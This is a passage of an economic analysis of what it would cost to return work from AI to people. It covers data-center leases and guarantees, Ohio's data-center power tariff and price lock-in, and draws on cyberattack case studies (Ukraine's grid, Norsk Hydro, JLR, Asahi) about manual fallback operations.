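*Ocado and nemlig* (ISN Magazine, 2026) reports that the Danish online supermarket nemlig became an Ocado partner in 2026. Nemlig was already delivering groceries, so it has another way of picking them. It can secure a fallback most cheaply before it dismantles that operation. It could keep part of the old warehouse running until the new one has been through a few busy Christmases, or arrange for a chain of shops to pick its orders in an emergency. Either option would cost money every year, whereas Kroger got the same protection from shops it was already running.

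## AI data centers, their leases and their power contracts

An insurer that hands its claims to an AI system usually doesn't own the computers that run it, which are in another company's data center. If the insurer goes back to clerks, it has no computers to convert and can just stop buying computing, unlike Kroger, which had to deal with its own robots. Data centers affect reversion less directly, through the price of AI and the companies that lose money if demand falls.

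### What each part is worth elsewhere

A one-gigawatt (GW) AI data center, which draws as much power as about 800,000 American homes, costs around $35 billion to build, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, estimates $50 billion to $60 billion, probably because it is assuming later, more expensive generations of chips.

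The cost shares below come from Bernstein, except the building's share, which is the remainder. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), puts the useful life of the main computing equipment at four to six years. The research group Epoch AI spreads the facility's cost over a longer period, about 15 years if its discount rate is near 10 percent. The last two columns are rough judgments.

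| Part | Share of cost | Life in years | Value to another AI company | Value for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 39% | 4–6 | High while the chips are recent | Low |
| Network equipment | 13% | 4–6 | Medium | Medium |
| Ordinary processors and storage | About 4% | 4–6 | High | High |
| Grid connection and power equipment | About 29% | 15 or more | High | High |
| Cooling | About 4% | 15 or more | High | Low to medium |
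| Building | About 11%, including land | 15 or more | High | Medium |
| Land | Not separate | Indefinite | High | Medium |

Accelerator chips do the arithmetic that AI models need. They are not very specific to their owner, because another AI company can use them equally well. They are specific to AI, however, because other buyers, such as laboratories that simulate the weather, don't need millions of them. Rivals might pay a good price for the chips of one failed AI company, but if demand for AI fell everywhere, they would be selling chips too. Similarly, when southern California's aerospace plants closed, the natural buyers of their machinery were short of work themselves.

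The grid connection is easier to reuse, since a new one of that size can take years to get. Google runs a data center in a former paper mill in Hamina, Finland, and cools it through the mill's old seawater tunnel. Factories could likewise take over a data center's site, although few need a whole gigawatt, so several would probably have to share it.

The location of AI data centers makes them harder to repurpose. Fortune (2026) reports that older data centers often occupied a single building in a city, while the new ones cover hundreds or thousands of acres in places such as the Arizona desert. The new ones also have expensive features that most tenants don't need. According to Quartz, a facility with the dense power supply and liquid cooling that AI requires costs $20 million or more per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $12 million for a standard one. A buyer who wanted only standard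 space would pay no more than the cost of a new standard building, so the owner would lose at least 40 percent of the construction cost.

The parts most specific to AI wear out first. Ten years after a data center opens, its owner will probably have replaced the chips at least once, but will still have the land, the grid connection and most of the building.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

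By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this total, compiled by Bloomberg, into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The companies count these commitments differently, and the total includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's orders for consumer hardware.

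These promises have grown quickly. Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet started at the same five companies at the end of 2025, about half the later figure. Alphabet's commitments rose nearly eightfold in a year, to more than $1 trillion.

Meta's share was about $825 billion. *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, divides this into $355.7 billion of leases that start between late 2026 and 2036, $454.5 billion of contracts that Meta can't cancel, and $14.7 billion for cloud computing over five years. Meta will owe less of the cloud computing amount if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. Like a second publisher for the printing press, another customer for the machines makes it cheaper for Meta to leave.

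Leases on American data centers used to run for 10 to 15 years. Some new leases run for 30 years, but others have an initial term of only four. Moody's attributes the short terms to the life of the equipment. A tenant that renews usually has to fill the building with new chips, which cost much more than the lease, and it doesn't want to commit to that years in advance. But the landlord is putting up a building that will last far longer than four years.

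### Who pays if Meta leaves Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how the two sides can settle this conflict. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the project and Meta owns 20 percent (Fortune, 2025). Beignet Investor, a company set up for the project, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for the 2.064 GW campus, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's figure for a center without its computing equipment. The bonds therefore seem to finance the long-lived parts, while Meta will have to buy the chips.

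Meta's four-year leases begin in 2029, and Meta can extend them to 20 years. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion, less than half of what Beignet borrowed. Investors who relied on the first term alone would have risked owning a campus in rural Louisiana with no tenant and much of its debt unpaid.

Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and an agreed threshold, up to a cap. The threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time.

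Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $25 billion. If another AI company wants the campus and the campus is worth $26 billion, Meta owes nothing. If demand for AI has collapsed and the campus is worth $10 billion, Meta owes $15 billion, as long as that is below the cap. Like Kroger's payment to Ocado, this would be part of the cost of leaving, but the amount Meta owes depends on how much value the campus loses without its tenant. Meta therefore in effect pays for the asset's specificity.

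For the first 16 years, Meta would thus bear most of the loss from weak demand. The venture's owners, and then the bondholders, would bear any loss above the cap, or the whole loss if Meta couldn't pay. After 2045 they would have no guarantee. Meta also carries much of the construction risk. The newsletter writer findvalue23 reports in *Study* that Meta must pay rent even if the campus is late, in return for credits that it recovers gradually, and must cover any cost beyond 105 percent of the budget.

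The rating agencies S&P and Moody's disagree about how much of Meta's guarantee to count as debt. S&P counts none of it, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. Moody's expects Meta either to stay and pay more rent or to leave and perhaps owe a large sum, but Meta's accounts list neither as a liability. Accounting rules exclude rent for later terms unless renewal is "reasonably certain", and exclude the guarantee unless a payment is probable. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted Meta's decision to keep the venture off its balance sheet but flagged it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

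S&P's appraisal may be right about the present but still be little reassurance, because Meta is most likely to give up the campus when AI has disappointed, which is also when other tenants will want it least. Also, Beignet had hired S&P to analyze the deal.

### Ohio's tariff as a credible commitment

Electric utilities face the same risk as Blue Owl. If a data center closes or never opens, a utility that built lines and substations for it will have stranded plant, which is equipment that no longer earns back its cost. The utility's other customers may then have to pay for it through higher bills. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio to adopt special terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025). The terms apply to new data centers with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

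The law firm Vorys sets out the main terms:

- The customer pays a minimum monthly charge for up to 85 percent of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The earlier minimum was 65 percent.
- The contract allows up to four years for the center to reach full load, then runs for at least eight more.
- A customer that leaves early must pay the minimum charges for the rest of the term or, where the contract allows it, an exit fee of three years' minimum charges.
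- Customers with weaker credit ratings and too little cash must put up more collateral.

Suppose a center reserves 200 megawatts at $100,000 per megawatt a year. Its full charge is $20 million a year and its minimum is $17 million. If it pays the fee and leaves with seven years to go, it owes $51 million instead of $119 million. The utility is then short by up to $68 million unless it finds another user for the lines. That should be easy while data centers are queuing for power, as they were in central Ohio, where AEP had stopped signing new agreements. It would be much harder if the whole industry shrank. PUCO had this in mind when it wrote of "data center industry-wide risks" in its order, which EPRI, an electricity research institute, quotes.

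Williamson recommended this kind of arrangement, which he called a credible commitment and compared to giving a hostage in a 1983 article. A supplier will invest in a specific asset more readily, and at a better price, if the customer stands to lose something by walking away. Collateral and an exit fee put money behind the customer's promise to stay, and Meta's guarantee does the same for Blue Owl. Klein and colleagues preferred that one company own both sides, but a utility can't realistically merge with every data center it serves.

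A credible commitment shifts the loss from closing a center to the party that chooses whether to close it, though it doesn't make the loss smaller. That party then takes the supplier's investment into account when deciding. This should discourage speculative projects, since a developer that reserves power at five sites but intends to build at only one would owe minimum charges at all five.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the tariff. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), it complains that AEP and PUCO offered no analysis to show that the minimum charges protect other customers. Its own expert testified that the charges could instead cost customers several billion dollars. The association also points out that AEP credited contractual minimums for part of its rising revenue, but higher revenue from data centers doesn't in itself raise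 anyone else's costs. Other customers could lose if the terms drove away centers that would have helped pay for the existing grid, or if the utility built too much because the minimums seemed to protect it from losses.

### How AI can stay cheap while investors lose money

The owner of an existing data center will keep it running as long as revenue covers the running costs plus whatever the site could earn in another use. Existing centers can therefore stay open even when the price of AI is well below the level that would justify building a new one.

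Of the 1 GW center's $35 billion cost, about $20 billion is for computing equipment and $15 billion is for the facility. Epoch AI converts such sums into yearly costs, including a return on the money, at 24 percent for equipment and 13 percent for facilities, which gives about $4.8 billion and $2 billion. Epoch AI's assumptions about power prices and usage imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year. If maintenance, taxes, staff and water add another $0.4 billion, running costs come to $1 billion a year.

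Suppose the center can handle a billion tasks a year, each of which would take a clerk 15 minutes, at a cost of $7.50. A company that uses AI for a task also spends $2 checking the result. The number of tasks and the cost of checking are invented to show how the price can move.

| Owner's decision | Yearly cost to cover | Price per task | Customer's cost with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new center | $7.8bn | $7.80 | $9.80 |
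| Re-equip an existing center | $5.8bn | $5.80 | $7.80 |
| Keep running the existing equipment | $1.0bn | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Nobody who foresaw these costs would build the center for this work, because AI would cost $9.80 a task and clerks cost $7.50. But suppose investors built it expecting more valuable tasks that never came. Competition among too many centers might then cut the price to $3 a task. The center would take in $3 billion and have $2 billion left after running costs, which is $4.8 billion less than its investors needed. Closing it would lose them the $2 billion as well. If the center has no other use, that $2 billion is its quasi-rent. Customers would pay $5 a task including checking, which would give them a strong reason to replace their clerks.

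If a data center's investors couldn't repay their debts, a new owner might buy the center at a discount and could run it with the same equipment at the same price. Long-term contracts also make the center more likely to keep running, because a tenant that owes rent and minimum power charges whether or not it uses the building will ignore them when it decides whether to run the machines.

This lasts only until the equipment wears out. At $3 a task, no owner would spend $20 billion on new equipment, so capacity would shrink until the price reached about $5.80. AI would then cost the customer $7.80, slightly more than the clerk. If the clerk cost $8.50 instead, AI would remain cheaper until the facility itself needed replacing.

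The lifespan of the chips affects a data center's annual cost far more than the price of power does. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW center has a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Bernstein's higher estimate of the power bill, $1.3 billion a year, would raise the running cost in the example to $1.7 billion, still less than a quarter of the full cost.

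Prices need not fall this far. While customers want more computing than the centers can supply, owners can charge more than the running cost. Because grid connections are scarce, an owner may also be able to offer the halls and the power to another company. If that company would pay $2 billion a year, the old equipment would have to bring in more than $3 billion a year to be worth keeping. New chips may also do more work per dollar, which would lower the price at which replacing the old equipment is profitable.

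### Does the spending lock society into AI?

The companies that made these commitments have an interest in continued use of AI. A law that returned some of the work to people would leave them paying the same rent for buildings they used less. Lenders share this interest, including BlackRock, which bought more than $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds. Utilities need someone to pay for the new power lines, and towns have come to count on the jobs and taxes. All of these groups could press a government to keep demand for AI high.

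Their interests differ, though. While the guarantee lasts, Hyperion's lenders can recover their money from Meta even if the data halls stand empty. AEP Ohio's other customers have a similar but weaker protection. Such credible commitments concentrate the stake in AI among the technology companies, so the other parties have less reason to defend it. But these companies are rich and politically active, so the total pressure to defend AI may not fall much.

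Towns have less at stake in these data centers than the size of the investment suggests. Meta expects its Hyperion data center to support just over 500 operational jobs, or one for every $54 million of bonds sold to finance it. Taxes may matter more to a town than jobs, but Epoch AI notes that most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and many data centers also get property tax reductions.

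The short life of the chips is the best reason to doubt a permanent lock-in. More than half the money goes into equipment that lasts four to six years, after which the owner has to decide whether to replace it. Regardless of past spending, buying the next set of chips makes sense only if customers will pay for them.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s suggests what could happen to AI data centers. Companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers then needed. One of them, Global Crossing, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with reported assets of $22 billion, and a Singapore company later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million. The network kept running, and in the following years cheap fiber carried streamed video and cloud computing, which had played little part in the original plans.

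Fiber lasts for decades, so the comparison with fiber fits a data center's grid connection and building better than its chips. The comparison also supports both sides of the argument. People found new uses for the cables, and investors' losses didn't force anyone to use them. But low prices encouraged people to build businesses and habits around fast internet access, which few would have given up afterwards.

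AI could become entrenched in the same way, through its customers. Suppose a company handles two million of the example's tasks each year. It replaces its clerks while AI costs $5 a task, then dismantles their offices. When the equipment wears out and the cost rises to $7.80, clerks would again be cheaper, by 30 cents a task or $600,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those savings are worth $6 million, so the company will stay with AI if switching back costs more than that. If many customers are in this position, data center owners can expect them to pay the higher price, which makes the next set of chips a safer investment.

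## Factories and power grids that had to run by hand

Few organizations have yet had to take work back from an AI system overnight. Kroger chose when to switch off its robots, and the Pentagon initially had six months to stop using Claude. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks on companies that used ordinary automation, such as remote-controlled switches and order databases. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015, the aluminum company Norsk Hydro in 2019, and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) and the brewer Asahi in 2025 left people to do by hand, without notice, work that machines had done the day before.

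All of these organizations wanted their systems back, so their experience shows whether people can take over and how much output is lost in the meantime, but not what it would cost to return to manual work permanently. Some AI systems are also harder to take over from than ordinary automation. An engineer can see whether a circuit breaker is open, but a clerk who takes over a half-finished insurance claim from an AI system may have to work out what the system had decided and why.

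### Ukraine's substations

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers who had broken into three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine opened circuit breakers at substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, operators saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves. They could not intervene because the attackers had disabled their keyboards and mice, according to ICS-CERT's *CYBER-ATTACK AGAINST UKRAINIAN CRITICAL INFRASTRUCTURE* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

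To slow the repair, the attackers also corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations so badly that the companies had to replace them. Without those devices, operators could not have closed breakers from the control room even with working computers. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand. This restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *PRECURSOR ANALYSIS REPORT* (2022).

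Accounts differ on how many substations the attackers reached. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, puts the number taken offline at 27 or more, but lists 30 at one company alone, Kyivoblenergo. ICS-CERT counted more than 50 where attackers had operated the breakers, which is more consistent with the Kyivoblenergo figure.

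Restoring power took hours, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still running the substations manually more than two months later. Keeping one person on site around the clock at each of 50 substations would have required about 210 full-time employees. The companies may have managed with far fewer by sending crews out only when a breaker had to be moved. Either way, the extra labor counts toward h, the yearly cost of human work in the reversion rule.

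ICS-CERT found that the Ukrainian companies had no plan for such an attack and credited their quick recovery to their experience with manual operation. It also noted that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. E-ISAC and SANS suggest that the Ukrainian companies made interesting targets because they had automated enough for someone to open many breakers remotely. When they added remote control, they kept the manual switches and the people who knew how to use them.

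The outage and the manual restoration are well established. The explanation for the restoration's speed is a judgment investigators made after interviewing the companies' staff, who had some reason to describe their own response favorably. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the alert, acknowledges that the team could not independently review the technical evidence.

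A second attack gives the explanation some support. On December 17, 2016, attackers cut power at a substation belonging to the Ukrainian grid operator Ukrenergo. According to *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the security researcher Slowik (2018), the company switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. But this attack hit one substation instead of dozens, and the 30-minute figure is for starting the restoration, not finishing it.

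Manual control worked in Ukraine because it didn't depend on the software that had failed. Operators could also open and close breakers from their screens, but not once someone else controlled the computers. CISA therefore advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". In a car, a mechanically linked steering wheel would meet that standard, but a joystick on the touchscreen probably wouldn't.

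### Norsk Hydro's output without its network

On March 19, 2019, ransomware encrypted files on thousands of computers at Hydro, which had about 170 plants and operations in 40 countries. The company shut down its network and refused to pay. Its communications chief, Halvor Molland, said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that for six to eight weeks, most of the group worked as though it had thrown its computers and phones out of the window.

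The attack affected Hydro's businesses unevenly. Its power stations and its bauxite and alumina operations, which supply the raw material for aluminum, ran normally. Its smelters and rolling mills also ran normally, though with more manual work. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the Norwegian smelters ran partly by hand as a precaution, to keep the attack from reaching them.

Extruded Solutions, which turns aluminum into components for carmakers and builders, suffered most. Two days after the attack it was running at half its capacity, and after a week it was producing at 70 to 80 percent of its normal rate (Hydro, 2019). Two days later, three of its units averaged 80 to 85 percent, and the fourth, Building Systems, had risen from 20 percent to between 40 and 50 percent in a day, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. In a later update, Hydro put the three units at around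 90 percent, with many workarounds still in use that varied from plant to plant. Hydro was also restoring computers during this time, and the figures don't separate the effect of those repairs from what people achieved by hand.

Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner, or about $90 million at the time. It had estimated the loss for the first full week at 300 to 350 million kroner, mostly from lost sales at Extruded Solutions. That week accounted for roughly 40 percent of the cost of a disruption that lasted up to eight weeks, so a fallback that works on the first day is worth much more than one that takes two weeks to organize.

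The difference between the units probably comes from how much information each product requires. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while workers at an extrusion plant need to know which shape, alloy and length each customer ordered, and Hydro's staff had lost access to the order books. Hydro hasn't published an analysis that would confirm this, but the two attacks of 2025 fit the same pattern.

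### Jaguar Land Rover and Asahi

JLR announced on September 2, 2025 that it had suffered a cyber incident and that its first response was to shut down all its global systems. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russians were behind the ransomware attack, which a loose group of cybercriminals had claimed. Car production stopped for about five weeks. It restarted in phases from October 8, according to JLR (2025), and returned to normal levels only by mid-November.

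People took over some of the paperwork, but this didn't produce any cars. Dealers registered each new car by phoning the British licensing agency, according to Autocar's *Police and cyber experts brought in as JLR remains crippled by hack*. They couldn't order parts, though, and they couldn't program the parts they had in stock to work with a particular car. JLR (2025) reported that it had set up a manual system to pay suppliers' outstanding invoices.

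JLR first worked on restoring payments and the supply of spare parts. By September 25 it had more computing capacity for invoices, and its parts center was returning to full operation, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). That was almost two weeks before any production line restarted. This order makes sense if unpaid suppliers might have gone bankrupt and left JLR without parts when its factories reopened.

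JLR recorded £196 million of costs from the attack for July to September and, according to Autocar Professional's *JLR Production Normalised, Demand softness now key Risk*, another £64 million for the following quarter. These sums exclude the lost profit on cars it didn't build. JLR (2026) reported that sales to dealers in October to December fell 43.3 percent from a year earlier, to 59,200 vehicles, but part of that drop came from the planned end of older Jaguar models.

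Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated a loss to the British economy of £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, affecting more than 5,000 organizations. Most of it was lost output at JLR and its suppliers. The estimate comes from a model and dates from October, before JLR had fully recovered. It isn't comparable with Hydro's figure, which covers only Hydro. Even a supplier with perfect manual controls would have lost its sales, because JLR wasn't building anything.

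Ransomware hit Asahi, one of Japan's largest brewers, on September 29, 2025, and stopped its systems for taking orders and shipping goods in Japan. Many of its Japanese factories stopped as well, but all six breweries were producing again by October 2. Staff took orders by phone and fax and wrote them out by hand. Electronic ordering began to return only in December. Asahi estimated that its October sales of beer and other alcoholic drinks in Japan were a little over 90 percent of the previous year's, while soft drinks reached only about 60 percent. Part of that gap is probably because Asahi gave its main beers priority while shipments were limited. The sales figures don't include the overtime or any customers who stayed with a rival brewer.

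Asahi could brew again within days because a brewery can package the same beer for hours, and a customer can order 200 cases by fax. A carmaker builds many versions of each model and needs the right parts to reach the line in the right order. That may be why JLR's factories stood still while Asahi's did not, but JLR hasn't published enough to show it. In its results, JLR says it "initiated" the stoppages itself, so some of its machines may have been able to run.

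### What let people take over

In all three companies, many of the machines still worked, but people lacked information. Hydro's plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had its orders on paper because the sales manager distrusted the computer system. He printed every order on Monday mornings and kept the pages in a ring binder. When the attack came on a Tuesday, the plant had a day-old list and carried on almost as usual. Elsewhere in the group, staff searched wastepaper bins in case someone had printed customer details.

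This is the clearest comparison in any of the four cases, because the plants belonged to the same company and faced the same attack. But the evidence covers only one plant and comes from managers' later accounts. Lichtervelde may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as having simpler orders. The binder also had to exist before the attack. That morning, nobody at headquarters could reach a printer, and executives wrote their warning to staff by hand.

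Separation between networks mattered too. Hydro's production machinery wasn't directly connected to the group's shared computer platform, so most factories could keep running for a while. Norwegian regulations require hydropower plants to keep their systems entirely separate, and Hydro's plants escaped the attack. JLR's worldwide shutdown suggests that its sites were harder to separate, though a company that doesn't yet know how far an intruder has got may sensibly switch everything off, however its networks are designed.

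Some Hydro plants had trouble with the machines themselves. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the company had sometimes gone too far with automation and removed "a few too many buttons". He thought it made sense to put some manual controls back. But workers at a plant in Portland, Oregon, ran machines by hand to fill particular orders, according to Briggs (2019) in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. The feature was published by Microsoft, which Hydro had hired to help with the recovery. Neither account gives the amount of output Hydro lost because it lacked manual controls.

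Molland said that some equipment was so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run it manually. Retired employees came back to help. Briggs describes them as people who knew the old paper system, whereas Molland emphasized their skill with the machinery, and they may well have known both. Molland would not go as far as the newspapers that credited pensioners with saving Hydro.

These retirees' knowledge was an unusual case of human asset specificity. It covered one plant's machines, so it was worth little to anyone else, and Hydro couldn't have hired people with it on the labor market, but the retirees offered it for free out of loyalty to the plant. No company can rely on that for long, because if the last people to run a machine by hand retired in 2015, most of them will be in their late seventies or older by 2030.

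### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

In the United States, the Ukrainian attack led to a law about manual backups. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016. They argued that the Ukrainian grid had recovered partly because people could still operate it by hand, and that American utilities should consider bringing back some older technology. Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill.

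The act required the Department of Energy to run a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories with companies that volunteered. The laboratories were to look for new kinds of weakness in energy control systems and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical systems, including analog and other nondigital controls, purpose-built control systems and physical controls. Congress authorized up to $10 million for the pilot and up to $1.5 million for a working group to draw up a national strategy, though an authorization doesn't itself provide the money.

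The main public results were guidance documents. In June 2022 the Department of Energy published a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing a plant from the start to limit the harm an attack could do. Engineers might include a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure regardless of the software's commands, or a way to run the plant by hand in a reduced state. An implementation guide followed in 2023.

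This is broader than the original idea, and arguably better, since a manual switch is only one way to stop software from causing damage. But the act didn't require any utility to install or keep manual controls, and there seems to be no public count of how many did so because of it. The act therefore can't be used to judge whether such backups are affordable across a whole grid. Voluntary guidance also does little to change the fact that a utility pays for the staff and equipment to keep substations people can operate, while most of the benefit in a blackout goes to its customers.

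### Whether a fallback is worth its upkeep

A manual fallback, like the flexible design in the earlier model, is an option that its owner may never use. It costs money every year, unlike a steering wheel, because records go out of date and people forget how to run the system by hand.

Suppose a factory loses $100,000 for each day it is shut down, and an attack would shut it down for 30 days. If staff could keep half the output going by hand, the fallback would save $1.5 million. If maintaining the controls and printing the records costs $30,000 a year, a fallback that was certain to work would be worth having whenever the chance of such an attack was above 2 percent a year.

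If nobody practises and the fallback has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. Suppose regular drills cost another $15,000 a year and raise that chance to 90 percent. The fallback then costs 50 percent more, but the threshold falls to 3.3 percent. With these figures, skipping the drills saves money but makes the fallback harder to justify. Drills can cost more than this, because a factory produces less during a shift run by hand, and inexperienced staff may damage heavy machinery or hurt themselves.

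A fallback can do harm if it leads managers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Ukrainian companies had backup power supplies to keep their computers running in a blackout, but the attackers used the supplies' remote-management feature to schedule them to switch off. The supplies were unreliable protection because they depended on the network they were meant to back up. A second AI model that runs in the same data center as the first would have the same weakness, as would written procedures stored only on the server that has failed.

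Plans can also prepare people for the wrong event. Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack but had not imagined one on this scale, although its managers still say the drills helped them organize. E-ISAC and SANS advise companies to practise for different scenarios because attackers change their methods. The Ukrainian companies had no plan for an attack but routinely operated equipment by hand, and their experience suggests that general practice may help more than a detailed script. That evidence is limited, and it may make fallbacks look better than they are, because a company that tried to run a plant by hand and failed has little reason to tell anyone.

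The objection that unused fallbacks decay applies most strongly to equipment and skills kept only for emergencies. It applies much less to a routine such as the weekly printout at Lichtervelde, which took a few minutes and was never more than seven days old. A plant manager could similarly have each shift run one machine by hand for an hour a month, using the printed orders. Workers would then find any missing button or outdated page on an ordinary working day, while the automated system could still take over.
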